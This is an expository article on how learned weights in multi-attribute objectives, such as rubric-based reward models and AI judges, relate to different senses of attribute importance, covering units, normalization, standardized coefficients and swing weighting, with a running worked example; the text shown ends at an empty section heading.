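# Weights and Importance in Learned Multi-Attribute Objectives

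## What a weight is and what importance can mean

A multi-attribute objective is a rule that combines several measured properties of an option, called attributes, into one score, so that a person or a program can rank the options. The attributes might be price and floor area for a house, or correctness and length for a written answer. Each attribute usually has a weight, a number that sets how strongly that attribute affects the score. Decision analysts, who help people choose when their goals conflict, were already reviewing ways to set these weights in the 1970s. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) mentions a model with 134 attributes, which analysts built to compare 43 system concepts for the US Air Force. Developers of AI systems now use the same kind of formula to grade the output of language models, and they often learn the weights from data instead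 of asking people for them.

A learned weight often doesn't show what matters most, though people tend to read it that way. This is partly because of how the weights are produced and partly because "important" has several meanings. Which attribute is most important can depend on the meaning used, even when everyone agrees on the weights.

### The additive objective

The simplest form, and the most common, is the additive objective:

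V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option, xᵢ is its level on attribute i, vᵢ is a function that turns that level into a score, and wᵢ is the weight. In the linear case, vᵢ leaves the level unchanged, so the weight multiplies the raw attribute. The nominal weight is the value of wᵢ in the formula.

One can write the same objective without weights. *Modelling preferences*, a text on multi-attribute value functions, gives the total as a sum of functions uᵢ(xᵢ) and treats the size of each function as the importance of its attribute. Since uᵢ = wᵢvᵢ, doubling wᵢ and halving vᵢ changes no score. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of vᵢ. Smith and Dyer use the standard convention in decision analysis, in which vᵢ is 0 at the attribute's worst level and 1 at its best, and the weights add up to 1. Learned objectives often follow no such convention.

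What vᵢ measures also matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies rubric grading, in which an AI judge checks an answer against a list of written criteria and the developer averages the results. The judge's score on a criterion is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Fan and colleagues split this score into a baseline, a gap Δ that appears if the answer meets the criterion, and noise. Meeting a criterion with weight w therefore adds wΔ to the total on average. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap had a mean of about 22 and a variance of about 86, so a standard deviation of roughly 9. If two criteria have equal weights, but one has a gap a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below, meeting the first moves the total about two and a half times as much as meeting the second.

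With three or more attributes, the sum also assumes, as Smith and Dyer explain, that a person's trade-offs among any of them do not depend on the levels of the rest. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, and who stops caring much about the pool once there is a park. Preferences over written answers may well have the same problem. Extra explanation can be worth reading only when the answer is right, but an additive objective credits the extra words equally when it is wrong. If the judge's preferences work this way, no single weight on length is correct, and a fitted weight will be some average over the right and wrong answers that happened to be in the data.

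### Three ways to fit the weights

An analyst can elicit weights by asking a person for them, or fit them to ratings, choices or benchmark results. The fitting procedure determines the units of a fitted weight.

Regression on ratings starts from options that a judge has rated as wholes. The analyst finds the weights that bring V closest to the ratings, usually by minimizing the squared errors. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, classed this among the "indirect holistic" methods, because the judge never considers the attributes one by one and need not be aware of them. Each weight is measured in rating points per unit of its attribute.

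Where the data are choices between two options, the usual tool is a logistic fit, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model when it serves to rank competitors. It sets the probability that the judge prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

so that equal scores give 50% and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. For a linear additive objective, V(A) − V(B) is the sum of each weight times the difference between A and B on that attribute, and the fit picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The weights are then in log-odds per unit.

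Chatbot Arena is a site where users vote between answers from two language models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) fitted these votes using a coefficient for each model's strength and terms for differences in length and in three kinds of formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also controls for loading time.

Whatever A and B have in common cancels out of the difference. As a result, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves a Bradley–Terry fit unchanged. Its scores can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different prompts.

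Regression and logistic fits are also the standard ways to build a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgments to score another model's outputs. Developers then train that other model to produce outputs that score well. Many reward models are neural networks that produce one number and contain no visible weights on attributes. Others have an additive objective on top of the network. In HelpSteer2, human annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Wang and colleagues trained a network by regression to predict the five ratings. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored rubric items. Their reward is a weighted sum of such scores, with weights fitted to a language model's rankings.

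The remaining procedure is to try many sets of weights and keep the set that does best on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues needed a single score from their five predicted ratings and settled on weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, leaving out the other two. They chose these weights because the resulting score best distinguished the better response from the worse one in RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons.

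*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of a coding agent's attempt before it finishes, describes a more systematic search. The algorithm changes one rubric weight at a time to whichever permitted value gives the best result, then tries moving weight from a criterion in use to an unused one. It repeats this from many starting points. On 3,410 pairs held back from the search, the share ranked correctly rose from 66.41% to 72.88%.

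Such a gain is good evidence that the new weights predict better, but much weaker evidence about any single weight, because pairwise accuracy depends only on which option scores higher. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged, and quite different sets of weights can rank the options in each pair the same way. The 0.8 on correctness in HelpSteer2 is part of a combination that did well on one benchmark, and no rater supplied that number.

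### A running example

Suppose a team has recorded a judge's choices between pairs of answers to factual questions. For each answer the team knows the correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the length in words. A logistic fit gives

V = 1.2 × correctness + 0.004 × length

The figures are invented, but a judge who favors longer answers is realistic. LMSYS found that length was the dominant style factor in its users' votes. An answer with correctness 3 and 200 words scores 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, and an answer with correctness 2 and 500 words scores 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4. Three hundred extra words therefore offset one point of correctness, and the model predicts that the judge will pick each answer half the time. If two answers are the same length but one point apart in correctness, the model predicts that the judge will pick the more correct one 77% of the time.

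Suppose that in a pool of answers, correctness ranges from 2 to 4 (mean 3, standard deviation 0.5) and length ranges from 100 to 900 words (mean 500, standard deviation 200). Assume for now that the two are uncorrelated.

The weight on length is 0.004 when length is counted in words. If the team had counted it in hundreds of words, the weight would be 0.4 and every score would be the same. The weight on correctness, 1.2, is 300 times 0.004, but that ratio does not show that correctness is 300 times as important as length, because it depends on the unit.

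### Six senses of importance

An observer can test someone's claim to prefer answer B to answer A by offering both and seeing which one they choose. In *Eliciting Information the Relative Importance of Criteria*, Mousseau points out that no comparable test exists for the claim that one criterion is more important than another. His own account, which builds on his work with Bernard Roy, starts from cases where criteria conflict. On this account, a criterion's importance lies in the set of situations in which a preference on that criterion carries over to the overall preference. In the running example, a one-point lead in correctness carries over whenever the answer is less than 300 words shorter than its rival. Mousseau regards a single number as a crude summary of this pattern across cases.

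He adds that the values of such parameters mean nothing until one knows the rule that combines the criteria. Weights are only one kind of parameter, and Roy and Mousseau's *A theoretical framework for analysing the notion of relative importance of criteria* (1996) also counts hierarchies of criteria and veto thresholds, which limit how badly an option may do on one criterion before that alone blocks it.

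Consumer researchers found the same difficulty empirically. *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement* (Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring an attribute's importance and found that they lack validity as measures of one thing. Much of the disagreement disappeared once the methods were grouped by the dimension of importance each one measures. For learned objectives, six senses of importance are worth distinguishing.

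The *trade-off rate* is how much of one attribute makes up for the loss of one unit of another. Here it is 1.2 / 0.004, or 300 words per point. The ratio of two weights measures this rate directly if the objective is linear and fits the judge. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies this to language models choosing between hotel rooms. It fits a logit model to their choices and compares the coefficient on a harbor view with the coefficient on price to estimate willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars. The estimates for the models were generally lower than those for human guests. Morton describes weights as exchange rates. The comparison is good because an exchange rate between dollars and yen does not make either currency more important. He considers it ill-formed to ask simply whether saving money or saving lives matters more, but people can say how much to pay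 for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives.

The *value of the swing* is what an option gains by going from the worst to the best end of a stated range. In the linear case, it equals the weight times the width of the range. The swing in correctness is worth 4.8 over its full scale from 0 to 4, but only 2.4 over its range in the pool. The swing in length is worth 3.2 over its own range in the pool. Under Smith and Dyer's convention, in which every vᵢ runs from 0 to 1, the weight is the value of the swing, and decision analysts have procedures for eliciting it in that form.

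Importance can also mean the *share of the variation in scores* that an attribute accounts for. An increase of one standard deviation in correctness moves the score by 0.6, and an increase of one standard deviation in length moves it by 0.8. If the two are uncorrelated, correctness accounts for 36% of the variance and length for 64%, so length produces most of the differences between answers in this pool despite its tiny weight. An attribute's share depends on both its weight and its spread, and when attributes are correlated, there are competing ways to divide the total.

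Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, revisits three kinds of importance distinguished by the political scientist Christopher Achen. Theoretical importance is the effect of a unit change, which Achen read from the raw coefficient where the attribute has a natural scale. Level importance is the coefficient times the attribute's mean, or how much the attribute contributes to the average outcome. Dispersion importance, for which Achen proposed the standardized coefficient, concerns the spread of the outcome. In the pool of answers, correctness ranks higher on level importance, at 3.6 against 2.0, while length ranks higher on dispersion importance, at 0.8 against 0.6 before division by a common constant, even though the two weights are the same in both comparisons. Achen thought that dispersion importance was seldom what researchers wanted to know, although they habitually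 reported it. Grömping concludes that none of the many available measures has a convincing theoretical basis, though some are useful for a crude assessment.

Importance can also mean the *predictive accuracy lost when the attribute is dropped*. In linear regression, this is the fall in R², the share of the variance that the model explains, after the analyst removes the attribute and refits. The loss depends on which other attributes are in the model. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so an analyst could probably drop either from a combined score and lose little accuracy, even if its weight were large.

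Studies that measure prediction often describe their results as what people value. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) uses SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, and finds correctness, plausibility and completeness among the top predictors of human preference. It suggests that annotators place particular emphasis on these qualities. They may well do so, but an attribute can also predict choices because it is correlated with whatever the annotators did respond to. *JudgeProfile* (2026) presents normalized logistic coefficients for 19 AI judges as the judges' priorities. It also reports that how well an attribute predicts a choice depends on which of 17 collections of response pairs is used, whereas a priority in the everyday sense would not change so easily with the test material.

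The *causal effect on the judge's choice* is how much that choice changes when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure it for length, one could add 300 words to an answer without altering its correctness and see how often the judge then picks it. The fitted weight of 0.004 predicts the result correctly only under the strong condition that nothing else that affects the judge's choice varies with length. When LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, the coefficient on lists was 0.111; it fell to 0.031 once length was added to the fit, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. The length coefficient could shrink in the same way if another missing attribute were added. LMSYS suggests one candidate, worked-out reasoning, which makes answers both longer and better. It calls its analysis observational for that reason, as does Arena's *Sentiment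 Control*, a later extension to the emotional tone of answers.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) tries to answer a causal question by estimating what the preference would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a model of an AI judge's preferences and then sets the length difference to zero. This improved the ranking, raising the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but an experiment on edited answers would be a better test of the causal claim.

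The last meaning of importance is the *priority a person holds*. Someone may believe, after considering what answers are for, that correctness matters more than length, whatever their past choices were. The priority can even be absolute, so that no gain in the less important attribute makup for any loss in the more important one. Decision analysts call this ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter, then by their second. Additive weights can reproduce it only under some conditions. In the pool, the largest possible difference in length is 800 words, worth 3.2. If correctness is scored in whole points, any weight above 3.2 per point ensures that the more correct answer always scores higher overall. If half points are allowed, the weight must exceed 6.4 per point. If correctness can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is large enough unless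 length has no weight at all.

### When an attribute does not vary

We can add a third attribute, safety, also scored from 0 to 4. The user cares a great deal about safety and, in another setting, would give up three points of correctness to avoid losing one point of it, which corresponds to a weight of 3.6. But all the candidate answers are harmless, so each scores 4.

None of the three fitting procedures can recover the 3.6. In a regression, a constant attribute adds the same amount to every prediction, and the intercept can absorb it. In a logistic fit, the difference in safety is zero for every pair, so its weight has no effect. A benchmark search finds the same accuracy at every value it tries. The weight is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind would determine it, though software that must print a number will often print zero. Mousseau notes more generally that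 when two options tie on a criterion, the preference between them gives almost no information about how important that criterion is.

The same attribute is then important in some of the six senses and unimportant in others, as the table shows. The causal entry assumes that the judge shares the user's preferences.

| Sense of importance | What it takes besides the weight | Verdict on safety |
|---|---|---|
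| Trade-off rate | The weight of another attribute | High: three points of correctness per point |
| Value of the swing | A stated range | 14.4 on the full scale, zero among the candidates |
| Share of the variation in scores | The spread of all attributes and their correlations | Zero |
| Accuracy lost when dropped | The other attributes and the judge's choices | Zero |
| Causal effect on the choice | An experiment that changes safety alone | Large: one point less cuts an even chance to about 3% |
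| Priority a person holds | The person's own considered view | Very high |

Decision analysts often meet this case and have a rule for it. Morton writes that a criterion should distinguish between the options, so an objective that fails to do so gets no criterion in the model, however important people feel it to be. If the objective varies only a little, he expects people to ask, "how come safety has such a low weight?" He recommends speaking of the weight of a particular swing. For example, Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, calls safety arguably the most important quality of a flight, but reports that statistical analyses usually cannot distinguish the safety records of comparable airlines. A model fitted to passengers' choices among such airlines could give safety a weight near zero, but it would be absurd to infer that passengers do not care about safety.

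HelpSteer2 provides a milder example. Its responses came from stronger language models than those in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, and mean coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. The correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because nearly all the responses were now coherent, so correctness determined which ones were more helpful. The annotation process also changed between the two datasets and may have contributed to the shift, but their explanation doesn't require any change in how much people value coherence.

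The same thing can happen within a single decision. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a logistic model to a language model's choices and computes each attribute's contribution to each choice from the difference between the two options on that attribute. When the options tie on an attribute, its contribution is zero, even if that attribute has the largest coefficient.

The missing weight doesn't affect the ranking of the present candidates, since it would add the same 14.4 to every score, but it can matter when later answers differ in safety. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Many of their 329 rubric items described behaviors that rarely or never arose in their experiments, so the data gave little information about those items' weights. They worked with 89 items, which were those that varied meaningfully plus all the items they meant to adjust by hand.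 This is reasonable as long as later answers resemble the earlier ones. In the running example, suppose the team keeps a safety weight of zero and a new 500-word answer arrives that is dangerous but fully correct. It scores 6.8 and beats a safe answer of the same length with correctness 3, which scores 5.6.

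## Units, ranges and normalization

When length was measured in hundreds of words rather than single words, its weight was multiplied by 100 and every score stayed the same. In any linear additive objective, rescaling an attribute changes its weight by the inverse factor and leaves the scores unchanged.

### The rescaling proof

Take V = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and replace attribute xᵢ with zᵢ = axᵢ + b, where a is positive. Then xᵢ = (zᵢ − b)/a, so

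wᵢxᵢ = (wᵢ/a)zᵢ − wᵢb/a

The weight on the new attribute is wᵢ/a. The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in every difference V(A) − V(B). These differences therefore stay the same, as do all rankings and predicted choice probabilities.

Fitted weights follow the same rule. For each set of weights on the old attributes, exactly one set on the new attributes makes the same predictions, so the best-fitting set before the change corresponds to the best-fitting set after it. (In a regression on ratings, the intercept absorbs the constant.) The argument doesn't apply if the fit penalizes large weights, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights and not just on their predictions.

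Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives a real example. When the logarithm of men's earnings is regressed on their height, the slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimeters and 1,549 in miles. The t-statistics and p-values are the same in all three cases. An analyst can get any ratio of weights by changing units. In the running example, the team could make the weight on length twice the weight on correctness by measuring length in blocks of 600 words, since 600 × 0.004 = 2.4.

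A common unit makes two weights comparable, but someone has to choose it. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each extra apple a week goes with 1.5 fewer visits to the doctor a year, and each extra orange with 0.25 fewer. Apples have the larger effect per piece of fruit. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar buys two apples or twenty oranges, which go with three and five fewer visits respectively. King then adds the patient's opinion of doctors, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a coefficient of 2. A point of opinion can't be converted into apples, and King thinks that no meaningful comparison is possible without such a conversion. Points of correctness and words have no natural common unit either. The trade-off rate of 300 words per point avoids the problem because it states both units.

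The constant b is harmless only because the objective is additive. If the formula also contains the product of two attributes, shifting one of them changes the weight on the other. Gelman models Americans' party identification, from strong Democrat to strong Republican, using inputs that include income, political ideology and the product of the two. The coefficient on income is −0.43 on the raw scales and +0.41 after he centers and rescales the inputs, yet the two versions fit equally well. The raw coefficient is the slope of income for someone whose ideology is 0, which is impossible because the scale starts at 1. The rescaled coefficient is the slope for someone of average ideology. Similarly, if a team added the product of length and correctness so that extra words counted for more in correct answers, the weight on length would describe answers with a correctness of 0.

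### The running example on four scales

Suppose the team gathers a second, larger pool of 1,000 answers to many questions and keeps the same judge and fitted weights. Correctness now covers its whole scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Length runs from 50 to 1,050 words, with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 300. The table shows the same two weights on four scales.

| Unit for each attribute | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Larger weight |
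|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point; 1 word | 1.2 | 0.004 | Correctness |
| 1 point; 1,000 words | 1.2 | 4.0 | Length |
| The range: 4 points; 1,000 words | 4.8 | 4.0 | Correctness |
| One standard deviation: 0.5 points; 300 words | 0.6 | 1.2 | Length |

The order of the weights flips at every row, but the choices and the trade-off rate stay the same. In the last row, one standard deviation of correctness (half a point) offsets half a standard deviation of length (150 words), so one point still offsets 300 words.

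The last two rows are both correct. The weights in the third row, 4.8 and 4.0, compare the best and worst levels in the pool, while those in the fourth, 0.6 and 1.2, compare answers that are a typical distance apart. The weights differ because most answers in this pool have a correctness close to the mean and a few are terrible, while the lengths are spread over their whole range. A developer who worries about the rare terrible answer has reason to look at the third row. The fourth is more useful for finding which attribute produces most of the differences in score.

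### Four ways to normalize

The last two rows are examples of normalization, in which an analyst subtracts one number from an attribute and divides the result by another: z = (x − c)/s. By the proof above, the weight on z is s times the weight on x. The choice of s therefore determines what the weight means, while c only shifts the scores.

*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) lists several common normalization methods. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest level in the data and divides by the range. Standardization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. An analyst can also fix two anchors in advance, such as 0 and 1,000 words, instead of taking them from the data. Gelman also mentions this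 option, giving the example of comparing a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old.

The next table shows the weight on length under each method, assuming an interquartile range of 500 words. The last column shows the effect of adding a single 5,050-word answer to the pool.

| Method | What the weight on length measures | 1,000 answers | One 5,050-word answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | Gain from the shortest to the longest answer | 4.0 | 20.0 |
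| Standardization | Gain from one standard deviation | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Robust scaling | Gain across the middle half of the answers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fixed anchors | Gain from 0 to 1,000 words | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Min–max scaling depends only on the lowest and highest options, so one strange answer multiplies the weight by five. Larsson and Wallin add that the extremes often depend on sample size. For normally distributed data, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten observations and about 6.5 with a thousand. An attribute's min–max weight can therefore double just because the team collected more data.

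Standardization is steadier, but it has its own weaknesses. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) compare it with min–max scaling in composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score, as university league tables do. They warn that standardization may work poorly when a distribution is very skewed or has long tails. It also makes successive editions of an index hard to compare if the means and variances change. They say min–max scaling helps with such comparisons because its scale is fixed, but this is true only if the developers keep the same minimum and maximum across editions, which amounts to using fixed anchors.

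Robust scaling hardly reacts to outliers, which is a problem when the outliers matter. It can also fail when half or more of the options share one level, because the interquartile range may then be zero. If every answer has a safety score of 4, as in the earlier example, all three methods that depend on the data would divide by zero. With fixed anchors at 0 and 4, the safety weight stays at 14.4 whatever answers are in the pool. The main drawback of fixed anchors is that somebody has to choose them for each attribute, which Gelman notes is difficult to automate.

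So far the team has only restated the weights of one fitted objective, so no ranking has changed. Rankings can change if the team keeps the normalized weights but recomputes the normalization when new options arrive. For example, answer A has correctness 3 and 200 words, and answer B has correctness 2 and 600 words. On the original scale, B wins by 4.8 to 4.4. Then the 5,050-word answer is added to the pool, and the range of length becomes 5,000 words. If the min–max weight on length stays at 4.0, each word now adds 0.0008 to the score instead of 0.004. Leaving out the constants, A now wins by 3.76 to 2.88, because a point of correctness offsets 1,500 words instead of 300. Refitting the weights after each change of scale would prevent this. Weights that a developer sets by hand don't get this correction, and people often fail to adjust the weights they state when a range changes.

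### The dispute over standardized coefficients

Social scientists often standardize attributes to compare their importance, and call the resulting weights standardized coefficients or beta weights. They usually divide the outcome by its standard deviation too, which rescales all the weights by the same factor.

King's most serious objection is that a standardized coefficient mixes an attribute's relationship to the outcome with the attribute's spread. He shows this with three observations in which X is 2, 4 and 4 and y is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardized coefficient is 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation, with X at 20 and y at 9.5, which lies exactly on the fitted line. The slope is still 0.25, but the standard deviation of X rises from 1.16 to 8.39 and the standardized coefficient nearly doubles, to about 0.98.

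He also argues that standardizing adds no information, so it cannot make incomparable variables comparable. He quotes Achen's line that "to replace the unmeasurable by the unmeaningful is not progress". In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, published in an epidemiology journal the same year, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) objected to using these numbers as measures of effect.

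Gelman accepts that standardizing doesn't solve the problems of causality or of comparison between datasets. But he considers the usual alternative worse, because researchers leave each variable in whatever units the data file used, and readers compare the coefficients anyway. In his party identification model, the raw coefficients are −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for parents' party, which makes race look twice as strong. But 0.49 is the effect of a single step on a scale with several steps. After rescaling, the coefficient for parents' party is 1.66, and the one for race is still −0.98.

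He recommends dividing by two standard deviations instead of one because analysts usually leave yes-or-no attributes as 0 and 1. Suppose the judge in the running example also favors answers that cite a source, with a weight of 0.9, and half of the answers cite one. This attribute has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its weight covers a step of two standard deviations, from no to yes. The weight of 0.6 for correctness covers only one standard deviation, so comparing the two makes citing a source look too important. Dividing correctness by two standard deviations raises its weight to 1.2 and makes the comparison fairer. This works less well for rare attributes. If only 10% of answers cite a source, two standard deviations come to 0.6, which is less than the full step from no to yes.

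The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. King allows that standardizing may be natural for some psychological and attitudinal scales, where the original unit means little, but wants researchers to justify it for each variable. He also reports an argument by Hargens that standardized coefficients can sometimes be the true parameters of interest, though he thinks others have refuted most of it. Gelman presents his rescaled coefficients as a starting point and a supplement to the original ones.

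For a learned objective, King's objection seems to rule out treating a standardized weight as a fact about the judge. In the running example, the standardized weight on length is 0.8 in the first pool and 1.2 in the second, although the judge is the same. The weight can still be useful as a description of one pool, as long as that pool contains the options the objective will have to rank.

### Variation within and between prompts

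Even then, the standard deviation of the whole pool can be the wrong one to use, because it includes differences between questions, and a judge may only compare answers to the same question. For example, a question about a capital city gets short answers from almost everyone, and a question about the causes of a war gets long ones.

Suppose that length has a standard deviation of 100 words among answers to the same question, and that the average length per question has a standard deviation of about 283 words. The variances add, which gives the whole pool's standard deviation of 300 words. If correctness varies only within questions, the standardized weights for the judge's comparisons are 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for length. The pooled weights were 0.6 and 1.2, so the order of the two attributes reverses again.

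*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. In HelpSteer2's training data, the share is 0.64 for complexity and 0.00 for verbosity. In the older HelpSteer dataset, the shares are 0.68 and 0.46. Complexity plausibly depends heavily on the prompt because a technical question needs a technical answer. The difference in verbosity between the datasets is harder to explain. HelpSteer2's raters may have judged verbosity relative to what the prompt called for, but the datasets also differ in their responses, raters and rating procedures, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate these causes.

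The within-prompt standard deviation equals the pooled standard deviation times √(1 − share), where share is the fraction of variance that lies between prompts. In HelpSteer2, the within-prompt figure is 60% of the pooled figure for complexity and equal to it for verbosity. An analyst who fits pairwise choices and then multiplies the weights by pooled standard deviations would therefore overstate the importance of complexity relative to verbosity by about two thirds. In HelpSteer, the same mistake would overstate it by about 30%.

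The problem is worse if the attribute is the score of a reward model trained on pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a Bradley–Terry fit ignores per-prompt constants, and that these constants can move the between-prompt share of variance to anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The training data therefore do not determine the score's pooled standard deviation. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models and about zero for human helpfulness ratings.

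Variation between prompts matters when a developer compares answers across prompts, for example to filter a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses by score, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserved every ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points out of 4, depending on the reward model. Pooled standard deviations are appropriate for filtering, and within-prompt ones for choosing between answers to the same prompt. Some training methods also divide rewards by their spread within a prompt, which affects what the model learns as well as how people interpret the weights.

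### Curved value functions

All of this assumes that an extra word is worth the same in a short answer as in a long one. If the value function vᵢ is curved, its slope varies with xᵢ, and the gain per unit from a small increase in xᵢ is the weight times the slope at that level, wᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ). In King's example, a rise in the cost of a basket of food from $10 to $11 is likely to matter more than a rise from $100 to $101, which is why economists usually work with the proportional change.

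Suppose the judge's preferences are really

V = 1.2 × correctness + 2 × ln(length)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 500 words, an extra word adds 2/500, or 0.004, the same as the weight in the running example. At 100 words it adds 0.02, and at 900 words about 0.0022. For small changes, the trade-off rate is then 60 words per point in the short answer and 540 in the long one. A linear fit would give length a larger weight in a pool of short answers than in a pool of long ones, and an analyst could easily conclude that the two pools had different judges.

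Taking the logarithm solves the unit problem for length. Switching from words to thousands of words subtracts a constant from ln(length), so the weight of 2 stays the same in any unit, and doubling the length always adds about 1.4 to the score. Gelman advises against rescaling when both the inputs and the outcome are logarithms, because the coefficients already have a clear meaning as relative changes. But logarithms do not work for attributes that can be zero or negative, and he considers them generally unsuitable for rating scales, so correctness would have to stay untransformed.

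### Weight size and noisy choices

In a logistic fit, the overall size of the weights also depends on how consistently the judges choose. Suppose a judge has underlying weights w*, which give the score V*, and that other influences on the choice add noise of scale s. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V\*(A) − V\*(B))/s)

The choices depend only on w*/s, the underlying weights divided by the noise scale, so the fit estimates this ratio. Doubling the noise scale halves every estimated weight, just as halving all the underlying weights would.

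Suppose the original judges, with weights of 1.2 and 0.004, worked carefully, and a second group hurried and produced weights of 0.6 and 0.002. Both groups trade 300 words for one point of correctness. A one-point lead in correctness wins 77% of the time with the first group and 65% with the second, but extra noise in the second group's judgments is enough to explain that difference. The smaller weights therefore don't show that the second group cares half as much about correctness.

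If a third group has weights of 0.6 and 0.004, its trade-off rate is 150 words per point, so its preferences differ from those of the other two groups. But analysts cannot tell from the weights whether this group cares less about correctness than the first group or more about length, because underlying weights of 1.2 and 0.008 with twice the noise would produce the same choices. They can therefore compare the ratios of weights across groups, but not the levels.

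Researchers who study consumer choice have argued about how common this is. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) describes the view that much of the apparent variation in people's weights is a pure scale effect, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others, which makes all their weights smaller by the same factor. It develops a model that allows people to differ in both scale and relative weights, and tests it on ten datasets. Since the choice probabilities contain only w*/s, such a model must rely on assumptions about how weights and noise vary across people.

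The noise comes from carelessness and from any influence on the choice that the formula leaves out. Adding a missing attribute therefore reduces s and tends to raise the other weights, even if that attribute is unrelated to the others. If a judge always picked the answer with the higher score, there would be no finite best-fitting weights, because multiplying every weight by ten would always improve the fit. A very consistent AI judge could therefore have much larger weights than a panel of people with the same trade-offs. Regression on ratings has a similar weakness, because a rater who uses only the middle of the scale will have smaller weights on every attribute than one who uses all of it, even if they agree on every comparison.

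## Swing weights and the dispute over stated importance

When an attribute's scale changes, refitting corrects a fitted weight, but a person who states a weight has to adjust it unaided. Decision analysts have argued for decades about how to get people to do this.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, points out that someone who calls salary the most important thing about a job would still turn down a job that pays only 10 Finnish marks more and is otherwise worse. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines value trade-offs by the amounts gained and lost, as in 300 words per point of correctness. The question "How important is cost?" leaves out both amounts. It could refer to a saving of £100 or of £100,000, and the analyst can't tell which the respondent had in mind. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight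 Multiple Objectives*, quote Keeney and his co-authors John Hammond and Howard Raiffa making the same point, and add that importance weights assigned without a range have no mathematical definition.

### How swing weighting works

Swing weighting replaces the question about importance with one about specific improvements. In Morton's example, a buyer chooses among five houses that cost between £120,000 and £220,000, lie in Zones A (central) to C, measure 500 to 700 square feet, and either have character or lack it.

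The buyer first imagines a house with the worst level of every attribute: £220,000, Zone C, 500 square feet and no character. The buyer then ranks the attributes by which they would most want to move from its worst level to its best. In Morton's example, the order is cost, closeness, size, character. The buyer scores the top improvement 1.00 and each of the others as a fraction of it. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores, 2.65, gives weights that add up to 1.

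| Attribute | Swing | Score | Weight | Weight if the top price falls to £180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £220,000 to £120,000 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Closeness | Zone C to Zone A | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Size | 500 to 700 square feet | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Character | No to yes | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

With these weights, House 2 is the best choice. It scores 65 out of 100, against 56 for the next best. It costs £180,000, has 600 square feet and character, and is in Zone B.

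The analyst can check a score by trade-off weighting. The buyer compares a small house at £120,000 with a large one at £220,000, and the analyst raises the price of the small house until the buyer likes both equally. Suppose this happens at £180,000. On this buyer's value scale for cost, £180,000 lies halfway between the worst price and the best, so the swing in size must be worth half the swing in cost, which agrees with the score of 0.50.

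### What halving a range should do

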